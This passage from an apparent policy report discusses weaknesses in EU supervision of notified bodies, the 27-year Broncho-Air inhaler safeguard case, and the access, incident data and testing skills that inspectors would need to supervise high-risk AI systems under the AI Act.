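The evidence is mixed on whether supervision of notified bodies has improved. The European Commission reports that national authorities suspended or withdrew between two and four designations a year from 2010 to 2012, but 72 in 2013 and 160 in 2016. It attributes the increase to stricter supervision. Part of the increase may be due to record-keeping, because the Commission's database had no category for suspensions before 2013.

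Some notified bodies also had no permanent full-time staff in the country that had designated them, and their parent companies outside the EU did the work. In 2020 national authorities and industry associations questioned the work of a notified body that certified protective face masks and had outsourced almost all of its activities. Its designation was not renewed when it expired, but by then Safety Gate had received many alerts about the masks.

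### The Broncho-Air inhaler

The safeguard procedure for reviewing national bans took so long in the Broncho-Air inhaler case that its outcome was of little use to anyone.

Germany banned sales of the inhaler in 1997 and notified the Commission in January 1998. The Commission did not adopt a decision on the ban until April 2023, by which time the EU had replaced the directive under which Germany had acted. Christoph Klein, an Austrian resident who had long pursued the case, challenged the decision, and the General Court (2025) annulled it on 12 February 2025 (Case T-394/23). The annulment left the procedure without a valid decision 27 years after it began, but did not establish that the inhaler was safe.

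This case is extreme, but the disputes over Brunswick's bowling machines and Orona's lift each took more than five years to reach a Commission decision. Firms contested all three bans, so uncontested ones may take much less time. During a dispute, a dangerous product may stay on sale in other countries, or a safe one may stay off the market in the country that banned it.

### What inspectors would need for AI

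Inspectors uncovered the fraud in the PIP case by looking at what the company was actually using. Inspectors of AI systems would need similar access, reports of harm, and the skill to test the systems.

Reports of harm are harder to get for AI than for saws. Doctors can record the cause when a saw cuts off someone's finger, but a rejected job applicant seldom learns that a biased program was at fault. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days of learning about them. But one employer with 30 applicants is unlikely to notice a pattern. Authorities would have to combine data from many employers or test the program themselves.

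Testing AI systems requires unusual skills. Latvia's case against a lawnmower began with one measurement, but a reliable bias test of hiring software can require thousands of job applications and a statistician. The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money and staff, including people who understand AI, data and fundamental rights. An authority could hire an outside laboratory, but the face-mask case shows that it would still need enough expertise of its own to supervise the work.

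The law gives authorities better access to AI than to many older products. They may demand the documentation and the data that a provider used to train and test a high-risk system. They can also see the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other methods have proved insufficient. However, much AI software runs on the provider's servers, so an inspector cannot buy a copy and test it in a laboratory. A dishonest provider could show inspectors a different version from the one its customers use, much as PIP hid its silicone. Inspectors could guard against this by also testing the system through an ordinary customer's account, without warning the provider.

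By December 2026 most of these powers were untested for high-risk systems. The rules for hiring software would not apply for another year, so authorities did not yet receive regular incident reports about it. Member states were slow to set up their authorities, which contributed to the postponement, but this does not show how many inspectors each country now has or what they can test.

Supervision of the most capable general-purpose models is further ahead, because the duty to report serious incidents and the AI Office's inspection powers already apply. But the Office supervises only a few providers, while national authorities will have to supervise far more firms that sell high-risk systems.
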